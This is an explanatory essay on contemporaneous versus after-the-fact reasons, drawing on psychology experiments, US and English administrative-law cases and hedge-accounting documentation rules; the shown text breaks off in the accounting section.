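# Reasons recorded at the time and reasons given afterwards, in law, accounting, science, medicine and AI oversight

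## What counts as a reason recorded at the time, and why later reasons are distrusted

A contemporaneous reason is one that someone records before or while making a decision. A post hoc justification is one that someone first offers after the decision, whether or not it is true. Courts that review government agencies, tax authorities, auditors, scientific journals and hospitals tend to give more weight to the earlier record, and in some settings the reviewer may not consider the later one at all. The same distinction now comes up for artificial intelligence, since many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer.

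The practice is based on the belief that someone who explains a decision afterwards, knowing the outcome and having a position to defend, will give a worse account than someone who writes while deciding. Psychologists have been testing parts of that belief for about fifty years, and their results support it, though less completely than the professional rules might suggest.

### One refusal, three dates

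Suppose a city licensing officer refuses a woman a licence to sell food from a cart because the pitch she wants is too close to a fire hydrant. The officer might write down that reason on Monday, after visiting the site but before deciding, or on Wednesday, in the refusal letter. Or the officer might send a refusal letter with no reason in it and first record the reason a month later, in a statement prepared because the applicant has appealed.

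The Monday note and the Wednesday letter both count as contemporaneous, while the statement for the appeal is a post hoc justification. All three use the same wording, and their dates alone don't show whether the hydrant made the officer refuse or whether a hydrant is a good ground for refusing. Those two questions are separate from each other and from the question of timing, and a reason can fail on any one of the three while passing the other two.

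A reason can be true and sound even if it is recorded late. The officer may have refused because of the hydrant, under a sensible fire rule, but not written that down until the appeal.

Now suppose the officer wrote the hydrant note on Monday and the fire rule is sensible, but the officer would have refused anyway because a cousin runs a competing cart. The note is then a rationalization, a stated reason that did not cause the decision. If the officer cites the hydrant to hide the cousin's business, the note is also a pretext. But a rationalization need not be dishonest. An officer who was unconsciously put off by the applicant's untidy form could write the same note in good faith.

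The quality of the reason can also be the only problem. The officer may have written the note on Monday and refused for the reason stated in it, but misread a five-metre rule as a fifty-metre rule.

Timing, quality and cause are not equally easy for a reviewer to check. A dated file usually settles the timing, and anyone who knows the fire rule can judge the quality, but nobody can look up the cause. Timing rules are appealing largely because they let a reviewer use the date as a stand-in for the cause. The stand-in is imperfect even in principle, because the officer may have decided before the formal decision. If an officer decided at first glance on Monday morning, wrote the note that afternoon and formally issued the decision later, the file would show the reason coming before the decision, although the officer wrote it after deciding.

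### How well people report their own reasons

The classic evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The two psychologists reviewed earlier experiments and ran their own, in which they changed one feature of a situation, measured its effect on people's responses, and then asked the people what had influenced them. In one study they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

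In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prime a later answer. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, made a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the priming raised the rate of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide is the best-known brand or that their mother uses it. When the researchers suggested the word pairs as a cause, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Even these reports matched the real influence poorly. For some target words no student reported an influence, and for others the number who did was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

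Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a choice often apply a general theory about what causes such choices, rather than consulting a memory of making it. For example, people explain their choice of a stocking by its weave rather than its place on a table, because only the weave is a plausible reason to like it.

In an experiment described in the same article, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea on a task similar to the licensing officer's. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the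 true effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so the reports on those ratings were no guide to the true effects.

A separate group of "observers" heard only a summary of the facts, without seeing a file, and guessed how each fact would affect a judgment. They were as accurate as the readers about intelligence and as inaccurate about the other judgments. This suggests that even an accurate reason need not come from self-knowledge, since an outsider could have supplied it using common sense. Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-file data found signs that readers had some access to their own reasoning, so the conclusion that they had none is probably too strong.

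Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A factor that doubles the rate of an answer may also matter less than the reason the person gave. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, whereas introspection concerns the process itself. That may well be a sound philosophical defence of introspection, but it is less useful to someone reviewing a refused licence, who needs to know what caused the refusal.

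These experiments are also hard to cite in favour of a timing rule, because the researchers mostly asked their questions within seconds or minutes. Nisbett and Wilson expected delay to make reports less accurate, because people forget what was in front of them and fall back on stereotyped explanations, but that was a prediction from their theory. They measured errors in prompt reports, and a refusal letter written on the spot could contain the same kind of error.

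The stocking study could show the problem only in the pattern across a group, but a later experiment showed it in individuals. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once on 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and on at most 26% when every later sign of detection was counted.

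The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman. Others still fitted the original choice, such as a smile credited to a face that was not smiling. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not the faces had been swapped. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the trick but were too polite to say so. The task was trivial, so nobody should assume that an officer who spent a week on a file could be fooled as easily. Still, the experiment shows that a person can defend a decision fluently and sincerely without truly remembering the reasons for it, and a reader may be unable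 to tell.

By the time of an appeal, the officer also knows more than on the day of the decision, perhaps that a fire has since broken out on that street. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that people who learn how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely all along. They also change their minds about which earlier facts were relevant, and were largely unaware of the shift. The reference entry *Hindsight bias* describes the best-known version of the experiment, which it credits to Fischhoff and Beyth. Students read an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the probability they would have given to each of four outcomes. Four groups were each told that a different outcome was the real one, and a fifth was told nothing about the result, to provide a baseline for foresight.

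Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures are from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Hindsight therefore justifies caution about reasons given afterwards, but a reviewer cannot safely assume that it has distorted any particular one.

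The best recent evidence that later reports can be accurate comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size or kitchen quality. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all the same choices, and earned money for accuracy, inferred the weights less accurately. Nisbett and Wilson had said that a claim of self-knowledge would need this advantage over outsiders. The correlations for homes were also well above the average of 0.44 that 147 decision scientists had predicted.

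The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues showed participants a list of the relevant attributes, repeated the choice a hundred times and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would think to list. An officer can probably say with some accuracy how much the hydrant mattered relative to the width of the pavement, but can't reliably say whether the untidy form mattered at all.

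### Thinking aloud and explaining

The main reply to Nisbett and Wilson bears more directly on timing. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the reliability of a report depends on what was in the person's memory when the researcher asked for it. In their model, whatever a person is attending to sits in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once, and the person can put those items into words directly. New items soon push the old ones out. Some of these pass into long-term memory, but retrieving them takes effort and sometimes brings back a similar item from another occasion. People fill gaps in memory by inference.

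It follows that someone who thinks aloud during a task gives the best account, someone who recalls a short task immediately afterwards gives a decent one, and someone who answers general questions much later may be mostly theorising. Ericsson and Simon held that many of the studies in the 1977 review had questioned people in this last way. A person asked why they suppose they accepted more electric shock than average, for example, is not being asked to remember anything. Ericsson and Simon also thought the delays in most of the studies were long enough to clear short-term memory, whereas Nisbett and Wilson said the questions often followed within seconds.

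Their evidence is strong for reports made during the task. In one card-sorting experiment they cite, participants stated a rule and then placed a card, and the placement followed the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards is very different from judging an application, and the result shows more clearly that participants followed their rules than why they chose them.

The wording of the question also matters. If a researcher asks whether someone used a particular intermediate goal, a yes is weak evidence, because the person could say it without remembering anything. It is much better evidence if the person mentions the goal unprompted. An appeal form has the same weakness if it asks the officer to confirm that the refusal was based on the hydrant rule.

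Under this model, even a record made at the time can be incomplete. Steps practised until they are automatic never pass through short-term memory, so an officer with twenty years' experience who refuses at a glance may have nothing to report on Monday or later. People under heavy mental load also tend to stop talking. For these reasons, Ericsson and Simon endorsed an older rule of thumb that such a record is fairly reliable for what it contains but unreliable for what it leaves out. A file note that mentions the hydrant but not the cousin is some evidence about the hydrant and hardly any about the cousin.

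Saying thoughts aloud might change them. The model predicts that plain thinking aloud will at most slow people down a little, while a demand for explanations will make them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, which pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people performed (a correlation of −0.03), but people who described or explained their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence. Both procedures tended to take longer than working in silence.

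This finding matters for institutions because official reasons are explanations, not transcripts of passing thoughts, and writing an explanation changes the thinking it describes. A psychologist who wants to observe undisturbed thinking should therefore avoid asking for anything like a statement of reasons. But a city might want the thinking to change, if having to explain a decision leads a licensing officer to reread the fire rule and find that it says five metres.

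### Expecting to answer for a decision

Whether having to explain a judgment improves it depends largely on when people learn that they will have to explain it, and to whom. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. Accountability could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People thought most carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience seemed well informed, cared about accuracy, and was more interested in how people reached a judgment than in the judgment itself.

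People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. People who don't know have to imagine several possible objections, so Lerner and Tetlock recommend treating thought as an internal dialogue. When people are asked for reasons after they have committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they did, and may become more attached to it than they were before anyone asked.

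For the cart licence, the date on the document matters, but so does when the officer learned that reasons would be needed. An officer who knows on Monday that an unfamiliar reviewer will read the reasons has some cause to test the hydrant objection before relying on it. An officer who refuses the licence on Wednesday morning and learns at noon that the file needs reasons is already defending a position, even though the note will carry the same date as the decision and most reviewers would accept it as contemporaneous.

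The benefits of accountability seen in the laboratory do not automatically carry over to working life, where people usually know their audience fairly well. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with professional staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led people to stress what was acceptable to the groups they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Experiments have generally favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their results, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews that research and points out its blind spots. A plausible risk of process accountability is that people learn which steps a reviewer looks for and document those. For example, an officer whose supervisor always upholds refusals based on hydrants might cite hydrants more often.

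### What a timing rule can achieve

Institutions may require reasons to be recorded at the time for any of several purposes, and the psychological evidence is more relevant to some of these purposes than to others.

The most obvious aim is accuracy about what caused the decision. An early record avoids the forgetting, and some of the hindsight and defensiveness, that build up before an appeal. It does not protect against influences the decider never noticed, or against a pretext the decider prepared in advance. An early date therefore makes a reason somewhat more credible as a cause, but does not prove that it was the cause.

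A rule that reasons must be recorded at the time can also make officers decide more carefully, because they have to produce a reason that will hold up when others read it. The rule can do this even if the written reason is not a complete account of the officer's thinking, but the officer must know about the requirement before deciding. If reviewers applied the rule only afterwards, to officers who had never heard of it, it could improve only later decisions.

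Assigning responsibility for a decision requires little knowledge of psychology. The city gave the officer the power to refuse licences, and the officer has adopted the reason in the refusal letter and can answer for it. If a lawyer works out the hydrant argument a month later, it may be excellent, but the officer, who had the authority to decide, did not base the refusal on it.

An applicant also needs a fixed set of reasons to challenge a refusal. If the city can move from the hydrant to the pavement width, and then to traffic, each time she answers its previous point, she can win every argument and still have no licence. Fixing the reasons at the date of decision prevents this. The problem would arise even if people understood their own motives perfectly and forgot nothing.

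These purposes can conflict. An exclusion rule bars a reviewer from considering reasons supplied after the decision. If the officer did refuse because of the hydrant, under a sound rule, but forgot to write that down, the reviewer has to ignore a true and good reason. If accuracy were the only goal, it would be better to hear the late reason and give it less weight because of the risks of memory and motive. An institution that cares more about disciplining its officers, or about giving applicants a fixed set of reasons to challenge, may accept the loss of accuracy. One that mainly needs a correct record for later readers has grounds to let the officer add the missing reason, provided that the original entry stays legible and the addition is separately dated.

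## Administrative law: courts that refuse reasons supplied later

When courts in the United States review a federal agency's decision, they judge it only on the grounds the agency stated when it acted. If those grounds are inadequate, the court normally sends the case back to the agency (a "remand"), even if the agency's lawyers have since produced a better argument.

Suppose a federal official refused the food cart licence and cited only the fire hydrant. If the hydrant rule did not apply, the government's lawyers could not save the refusal by pointing out that the pavement was too narrow. But the agency could reconsider the application and refuse it again because of the pavement. Critics and defenders of the rule disagree mainly about whether making the agency decide again is worth the trouble.

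### Chenery and the judgment an agency had not made

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a dispute about a utility holding company's reorganisation plan, which needed the Commission's approval. While the Commission was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of the roughly 159,000 preferred shares, which the final plan would have converted into more valuable stock in a new company. The Commission accepted that the managers had bought openly, honestly and at a fair price, but ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. Its reason was that earlier court decisions already barred people in positions of trust from trading in this way.

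The justices found no such bar in those decisions. By then the Commission's lawyers were arguing instead that the Commission knew from long experience how much control managers have over the timing and terms of a reorganisation, and that this justified a strict ban even where a particular purchase was fair. The Court thought the Commission might well have the power to adopt such a policy, but the Commission had not done so in its decision. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Commission's action must be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

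This is stricter than the way appeal courts treat other courts. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court will usually uphold the result, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter compared the Commission to a jury instead. When a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find, appeal judges cannot supply a finding that the jury did not make. Congress had likewise given the Commission, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. If the judges had upheld the order on a policy the Commission had never adopted, they would have been making the policy choice for it. Frankfurter added that courts cannot review a decision unless they know what it was based on.

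So the original argument for the rule was about who had the authority to decide, not whether officials could be trusted to explain themselves later.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Commission's reasoning was already clear. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under their own plan. Black expected the Commission to change the form of its decision, but could not see how more words would make its purpose clearer. When the case came back in 1947, Justice Frank Murphy wrote that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court let the order stand. The managers lost their profit, but only after the Commission itself had made the judgment its lawyers had urged four years earlier.

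A ruling from January 2026 is a simple example of the rule. A doctor had asked the Department of Health and Human Services to reconsider its refusal to remove a hospital's report about him from a national database. The department replied that he was "not eligible" for further review. When he sued, its lawyers said that it had examined his new evidence and rejected his request on the merits. Judge Andrew Oldham (2026), in *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, held for a federal appeals court that the judges could not accept this account, because the department had not given it to the doctor at the time. The department lost because the reason it had given him was wrong under its own guidebook, and the court did not need to determine whether anyone had examined the evidence.

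Oldham relied on *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), in which the Supreme Court said that judges may not accept "post hoc rationalizations" from an agency's lawyers. Judges use that phrase more broadly than a psychologist would, to cover any reason given too late, including a true one.

A reason given at the time must also be sufficient to support the whole decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the cancellation of a safety regulation that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road safety agency had cancelled it because it came to believe that the automatic seatbelts would not protect people well. The Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone, since it had found airbags effective and its reason applied only to the seatbelts.

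### Two memos on one decision

The leading modern example involves Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, or DACA. From 2012, this programme let certain people who had entered the United States without authorisation as children apply for a renewable two-year reprieve from deportation. The reprieve also made them eligible for work permits and some public benefits. About 700,000 people had used the programme by the time the government tried to end it.

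In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful because it had the same defects an appeals court had identified in a related programme for parents. The next day the department's acting secretary, Elaine Duke, wrote a memo ending DACA, and the only reason she gave was that it was unlawful.

Several groups sued. One district court found Duke's explanation too thin but delayed its order for 90 days so that the department could issue a fuller explanation. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memo that declined to disturb Duke's decision and gave three reasons for thinking it sound. She agreed that DACA was unlawful. She added that, even if it was lawful, its legality was doubtful enough for the department to avoid it. She also thought it bad policy, because Congress should decide on relief for whole classes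 of people, officials should use their discretion case by case, and the government should make clear that it would enforce immigration law against everyone.

The government had a better argument for considering this memo than agencies usually have for their late reasons, because a court had invited it and it came from the official in charge of immigration policy rather than from a lawyer preparing for a hearing. The Supreme Court still refused to consider it, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts (2020) explained in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* that an agency has two options after a remand. It can explain more fully the reasoning it had at the time of its original decision, without adding new reasons. Or it can make a new decision, for any reasons it likes, if it follows the procedure that a new decision requires.

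Nielsen left Duke's decision in place and chose to elaborate on the reasons for it. The government later described her memo as additional explanation for the decision. Duke had relied only on illegality, so Nielsen's policy reasons and her point about legal doubt were both new, and the Court would not consider either.

That left Duke's own memo, in which Roberts found the same mistake the road safety agency had made. The legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits. Even if it was correct, the department could have withdrawn those benefits and kept the reprieve from deportation. Duke ended both and gave no reason for ending the reprieve. The government lost because its explanation was inadequate. The Court did not decide whether DACA was lawful, and all parties agreed that the department could end it.

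Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the Court should have looked to Nielsen's memo instead of Duke's, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. Nielsen's memo left the decision as Duke's and added reasons that Duke had not given. Kavanaugh's view is attractive because the exclusion rule would not have kept out any of Nielsen's three reasons if she had written that she was now ending DACA herself. But she would then have taken responsibility for a new decision in 2018, partly on policy grounds.

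### Why a timely reason may still not be the real one

An agency can satisfy the exclusion rule with a rationalization, because courts don't normally check whether the stated reason was the officials' real reason.

Courts have long avoided asking officials how they reached their decisions. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that a trial court should not have let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about this, any more than it would let them question a judge. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) kept this as the normal position. Where officials have made formal findings, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before a court will ask what they were thinking. Judges have institutional reasons for this restraint, but psychology also offers some support for it. An official who testified would have a great deal at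 stake and would be explaining the causes of a decision after the fact, which is the kind of account Nisbett and Wilson found unreliable.

The best-known exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the answers would help the government enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded the voting rights explanation was a pretext and refused to let the decision stand on it.

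Benjamin Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021), notes that Roberts was the only member of the majority to rely on pretext alone. The Secretary's stated reason was on record in time, and Roberts accepted that it was adequate in substance, but he rejected it because it was not the real one. He could do so only because the challengers had obtained evidence of what happened behind the official explanation, which most people who sue an agency never see.

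The following year, the Court looked less closely at the decision to end DACA. The challengers also claimed that discrimination had motivated the decision. Harold Krent (2022) points out in *The Roberts Court's Review of Administrative Action* that the Court rejected this claim partly because it saw nothing irregular in the steps leading up to the decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed, because she thought such an abrupt change of position plausibly suggested a motive other than doubts about legality.

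Krent finds the same pattern in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), where the Court upheld President Trump's third attempt to restrict travel from several countries. Opponents cited the President's earlier statements about Muslims as evidence of bias. The Court gave weight to the order's neutral wording and to the worldwide review that several agencies carried out before Trump signed it. Orderly procedure makes a careless decision less likely, but it is weaker evidence of an honest one, because officials with a hidden motive can follow it too.

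The exclusion rule does ensure that someone with authority has adopted a particular ground and must defend it in court. It does not matter who first thought of the ground or who drafted it, which is one reason agencies' use of AI to write their reasons raises awkward questions.

### Three defences of the rule

Agencies face a stricter rule than other public bodies. Courts often uphold statutes for reasons that Congress never mentioned, as Kevin Stack observes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007). He explains the difference by arguing that agencies exercise power delegated by Congress, and that the delegation is valid only if the agency must state its grounds for using that power. An argument that first appears in a lawyer's brief does not meet this condition. If courts insist on the original grounds, they can be sure that officials who answer to the public have accepted them.

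This account fits the first *Chenery* case and the doctor's case well. It fits the DACA case less well, because Nielsen was the kind of accountable official Stack has in mind, and she had signed the reasons that the Court refused to consider.

Eidelson, who was co-counsel for some of the challengers in the DACA case, offers an explanation that also covers Nielsen's memo. He argues that Roberts used the rule to make sure the administration faced the appropriate political consequences for its choice. An official who claims that the law left no alternative can escape some of the blame for an unpopular decision. If the official gives policy reasons nine months later, in a document that few people notice, the public has already reacted to the wrong explanation. Eidelson compares this to declining to visit an elderly relative in a nursing home. The relative would judge someone who feared passing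 on an infection very differently from someone who wanted to stay home and watch television.

Krent finds this plausible but thinks the Court cares more about making agencies deliberate. An agency that cannot repair its reasons later has to think before it announces a decision. Krent cites other cases with a similar effect, such as *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), in which the Court said that an agency must give a more substantial justification for a new policy if people have come to rely heavily on the old one. Lerner and Tetlock's review of accountability experiments gives Krent's argument some support.

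Courts rarely look for officials' hidden motives, which gives some reason to prefer Krent's account. If the courts' main purpose were to tell the public why officials really acted, one would expect judges to look for such motives fairly often. A rule that encourages careful preparation can work without that search. Still, Eidelson better explains why the Court would not accept a considered memo from a cabinet secretary.

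### What happens after a remand

All of these arguments are much weaker if a remand does not change what the agency does next. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, pointed out that administrative lawyers usually assume that it does, although much of the case for judicial review depends on it.

Some remands look like a formality. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. Glicksman and Hammond (2017) describe the remand in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*. A lower court left the regulation in force while the agency reconsidered it. Most of the electric utilities that had brought the challenge wanted this, because they had already invested in the equipment needed to comply. The agency reissued the regulation within months, relying on cost figures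 already in its files. It had assembled many of those figures after it first decided to regulate.

A remand can also produce no result for years. The same agency once took fifteen years to reissue a set of air pollution regulations that a court had sent back without cancelling them or setting a deadline. Glicksman and Hammond suspect that, unless a court gives specific and enforceable instructions, agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as they had originally. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

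The most detailed figures come from immigration cases. For *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (2021), Walker and Saywell used freedom of information requests to obtain the government's later decisions in 213 cases that appeals courts had sent back.

| Result after remand | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The noncitizen won at least some of the relief originally sought | 108 | 50.7% |
| The noncitizen lost outright | 44 | 20.7% |
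| The government ended or closed the proceedings | 34 | 16.0% |
| Other results, including cases still pending | 27 | 12.7% |

These people plainly gained more than "more words". But we can't tell from the figures how many won because the agency had to reconsider its reasoning. Some may have won because their circumstances, or conditions in their home countries, had changed while they waited. They were also an unusual group. More than nine in ten had a lawyer, compared with fewer than two in five people in deportation proceedings generally, and an appeals court had already found something wrong with the decision in each case. At least four of the cases that the government closed ended because the person had died.

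Walker and Saywell found that the government took 2.2 years on average to reach its last recorded decision, with a median of 1.6 years and a maximum of 9.2. One asylum case that the Supreme Court sent back in 2009 spent more than eleven years with the agency. Delay may seriously harm someone who fears deportation, although it can also give them time to qualify for another kind of relief.

Walker and Saywell think remands are worthwhile despite this drawback because they can help people who never reach a court. Federal appeals courts review less than 2% of immigration decisions. If judges corrected those few themselves, the agency could leave its usual practice unchanged, but having to redo the work gives it a reason to get more cases right at the start. Some evidence suggests that agencies pay attention to remands. The Board of Immigration Appeals discussed the court's reasons in 168 of the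 213 cases, and officials at several other agencies told researchers that they used remands in training and internal guidance. However, the study did not measure whether decisions in other cases improved.

Judges do not always follow the rule. Walker's earlier study of immigration appeals found that courts refused to apply it in about one case in five. Some courts feared that the agency would just find another reason to say no, and one compared repeated remands to Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow never reaches its target. In 1969, Judge Henry Friendly looked for a clear principle and concluded that knowing when to send a case back was perhaps "more an art than a science".

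*Chenery Unmasked* treats such departures as evidence that the rule is too rigid. It argues that later reasons are sometimes sensible, that courts already make exceptions without admitting it, and that they should openly adopt a flexible standard. It adds that judges created the rule and that the Constitution does not prevent them from changing it.

An open exception to the rule against late reasons would be more honest than a hidden one, but people challenging a decision would lose the fixed set of reasons that the rule now gives them. A flexible standard seems easiest to defend when the late reason is narrow and undisputed, such as a date the agency left out of its letter. It is harder to defend when the reason involves a choice the agency never made.

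### When an error makes no difference

In 1946, three years after the first *Chenery* decision, Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most court challenges to federal agencies. The Act directs judges to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error". In ordinary litigation, this means that a court should not overturn a decision because of a harmless mistake. But if a court must normally send a faulty decision back so that the agency can decide whether to keep it, it is hard to see when the court may call the fault harmless and let the decision stand.

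For decades the Supreme Court dealt with *Chenery* and harmless error separately. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) it applied the ordinary harmless error rule to an agency without mentioning *Chenery*. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), a banking regulator had removed a bank's chief executive, barred him from the industry and fined him. An appeals court found legal errors in the regulator's decision but upheld it because there was plenty of evidence of mismanagement. The Supreme Court applied *Chenery* and held that the appeals court should have sent the case back to the regulator, but it did not mention prejudicial error. The law professor Nicholas Bagley criticises both decisions in *A Small Step to a Better APA*, a 2025 post on the Notice & Comment blog.

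The Court finally considered the two rules together in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had suggested that companies applying to sell e-cigarettes submit their marketing plans, including any measures to check buyers' ages. It then refused applications for flavoured products without reading the plans. The agency no longer disputed that it had changed its position, but argued that the change was harmless because every similar plan it had read from other companies had been inadequate.

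An appeals court relied on *Calcutt* to reject that argument. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the appeals court had read *Calcutt* too broadly and told it to reconsider. Laura Dolbow explains in The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* that a remand may be unnecessary if the error had no bearing on the procedure or substance of the decision. But an agency cannot always avoid a remand merely by showing that it would have reached the same result. The justices said that they were not offering a complete answer.

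Part of the difficulty is that a judge applying *Chenery* only has to compare the agency's arguments with its stated grounds, but a judge who calls an error harmless has to decide whether it affected the result. The most obvious evidence will often be the agency's own assurance that it did not, which is itself a post hoc justification from a party with an interest in the answer.

Bagley still thinks courts should excuse more errors. He argues that officials have many other reasons to do their work properly, and that few would do it carelessly in the hope that a lawyer might defend it years later. That seems right for minor factual errors. It is less convincing where an agency has skipped a step it had told people it would take, because such a promise is worth little if the agency can break it and then say the step would have made no difference.

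So far the 2025 decision has not displaced the stricter approach. When Oldham ruled on the doctor's request the following January, he quoted *Calcutt* and did not discuss harmless error.

### The English approach

English judges have more discretion to hear a late explanation. The leading case is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), which concerned a family who had left Greece and asked a London council for housing. The council refused, saying in its decision letter that it did not accept their account of being harassed in Greece. After they went to court, the responsible officer gave evidence that he had assumed the account was true but decided that they could reasonably have stayed there anyway.

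The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this new reason, even though the court had a sworn statement about what the officer really thought. It said that courts may accept later evidence that clarifies the reasons in a decision letter and, in exceptional cases, evidence that corrects or adds to them, but that they should be very cautious about evidence that contradicts or replaces the original reasons.

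English courts distinguish between explaining a reason and replacing it, much as Roberts did when he said that an agency may elaborate but not add. But an English judge can often hear the explanation during the original case and decide how much weight it deserves, while an American agency usually has to wait until the court sends the case back before offering one. A London officer who had refused the cart because of "fire safety" could therefore probably explain to the court that this meant the hydrant, but an officer who had cited the hydrant would be most unlikely to persuade the court to consider the pavement instead.

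## Accounting and tax: no dated document, no favourable treatment

A federal agency that loses in court because it gave its reason too late can usually go back and decide again. Some accounting and tax rules are stricter, and allow a company favourable treatment only if it had written a particular document by a particular date. A later explanation, however good, can't replace that document.

A licensing officer's note is evidence about why the officer refused a licence, whereas the paperwork for a financial hedge is closer to a commitment, because it fixes how the company will report a result that nobody knows yet.

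### Naming a hedge before the result is known

A hedge is a contract that a company takes out to offset a risk elsewhere in its business. For example, an airline that will need fuel next year can sign a contract now that pays out if fuel prices rise. If prices fall, the airline loses money on the contract but saves on fuel.

Companies normally count changes in the value of such a contract towards profit straight away, while next year's fuel does not affect profit until next year. A sensible hedge can therefore make a single year look much better or worse than it was. Hedge accounting lets the company instead keep the contract's gains and losses in a separate reserve until the purchase or sale it was protecting takes place. Any part of the gain or loss that does not offset the risk still goes to profit at once.

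Hedge accounting is optional, and a company would naturally like to use it for losses but not for gains. Paragraph 6.4.1 of IFRS 9, the international standard on financial instruments, prevents this by requiring the company to formally designate the hedge when it begins and write down its objective and strategy. At that time, the company must also identify the hedging contract, the item it is hedging and the kind of risk, and explain how it will judge whether the hedge is working. The paragraph appears in the AASB's *Chapter 6 Hedge accounting*, the Australian edition of the standard.

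The American rule, ASC 815, is similar. The reason, according to Deloitte's *Hedge Designation Documentation*, is that a company allowed to do the paperwork later could choose the hedged item, or the test of whether the hedge worked, to get the accounting result it wanted.

An example shows how much that freedom would be worth. Suppose a company signs a contract that is equally likely to gain or lose 2 million by the end of the year. The company also plans a sale next year that the contract could plausibly protect, and changes in the contract's value would exactly offset changes in the value of the sale. The contract's effect on this year's reported profit depends on when the company decides whether to call it a hedge.

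| When the company decides | Contract gains 2 million | Contract loses 2 million | Average effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: not a hedge | +2 million | −2 million | 0 |
| At the start: a hedge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After seeing the result | +2 million | 0 | +1 million |

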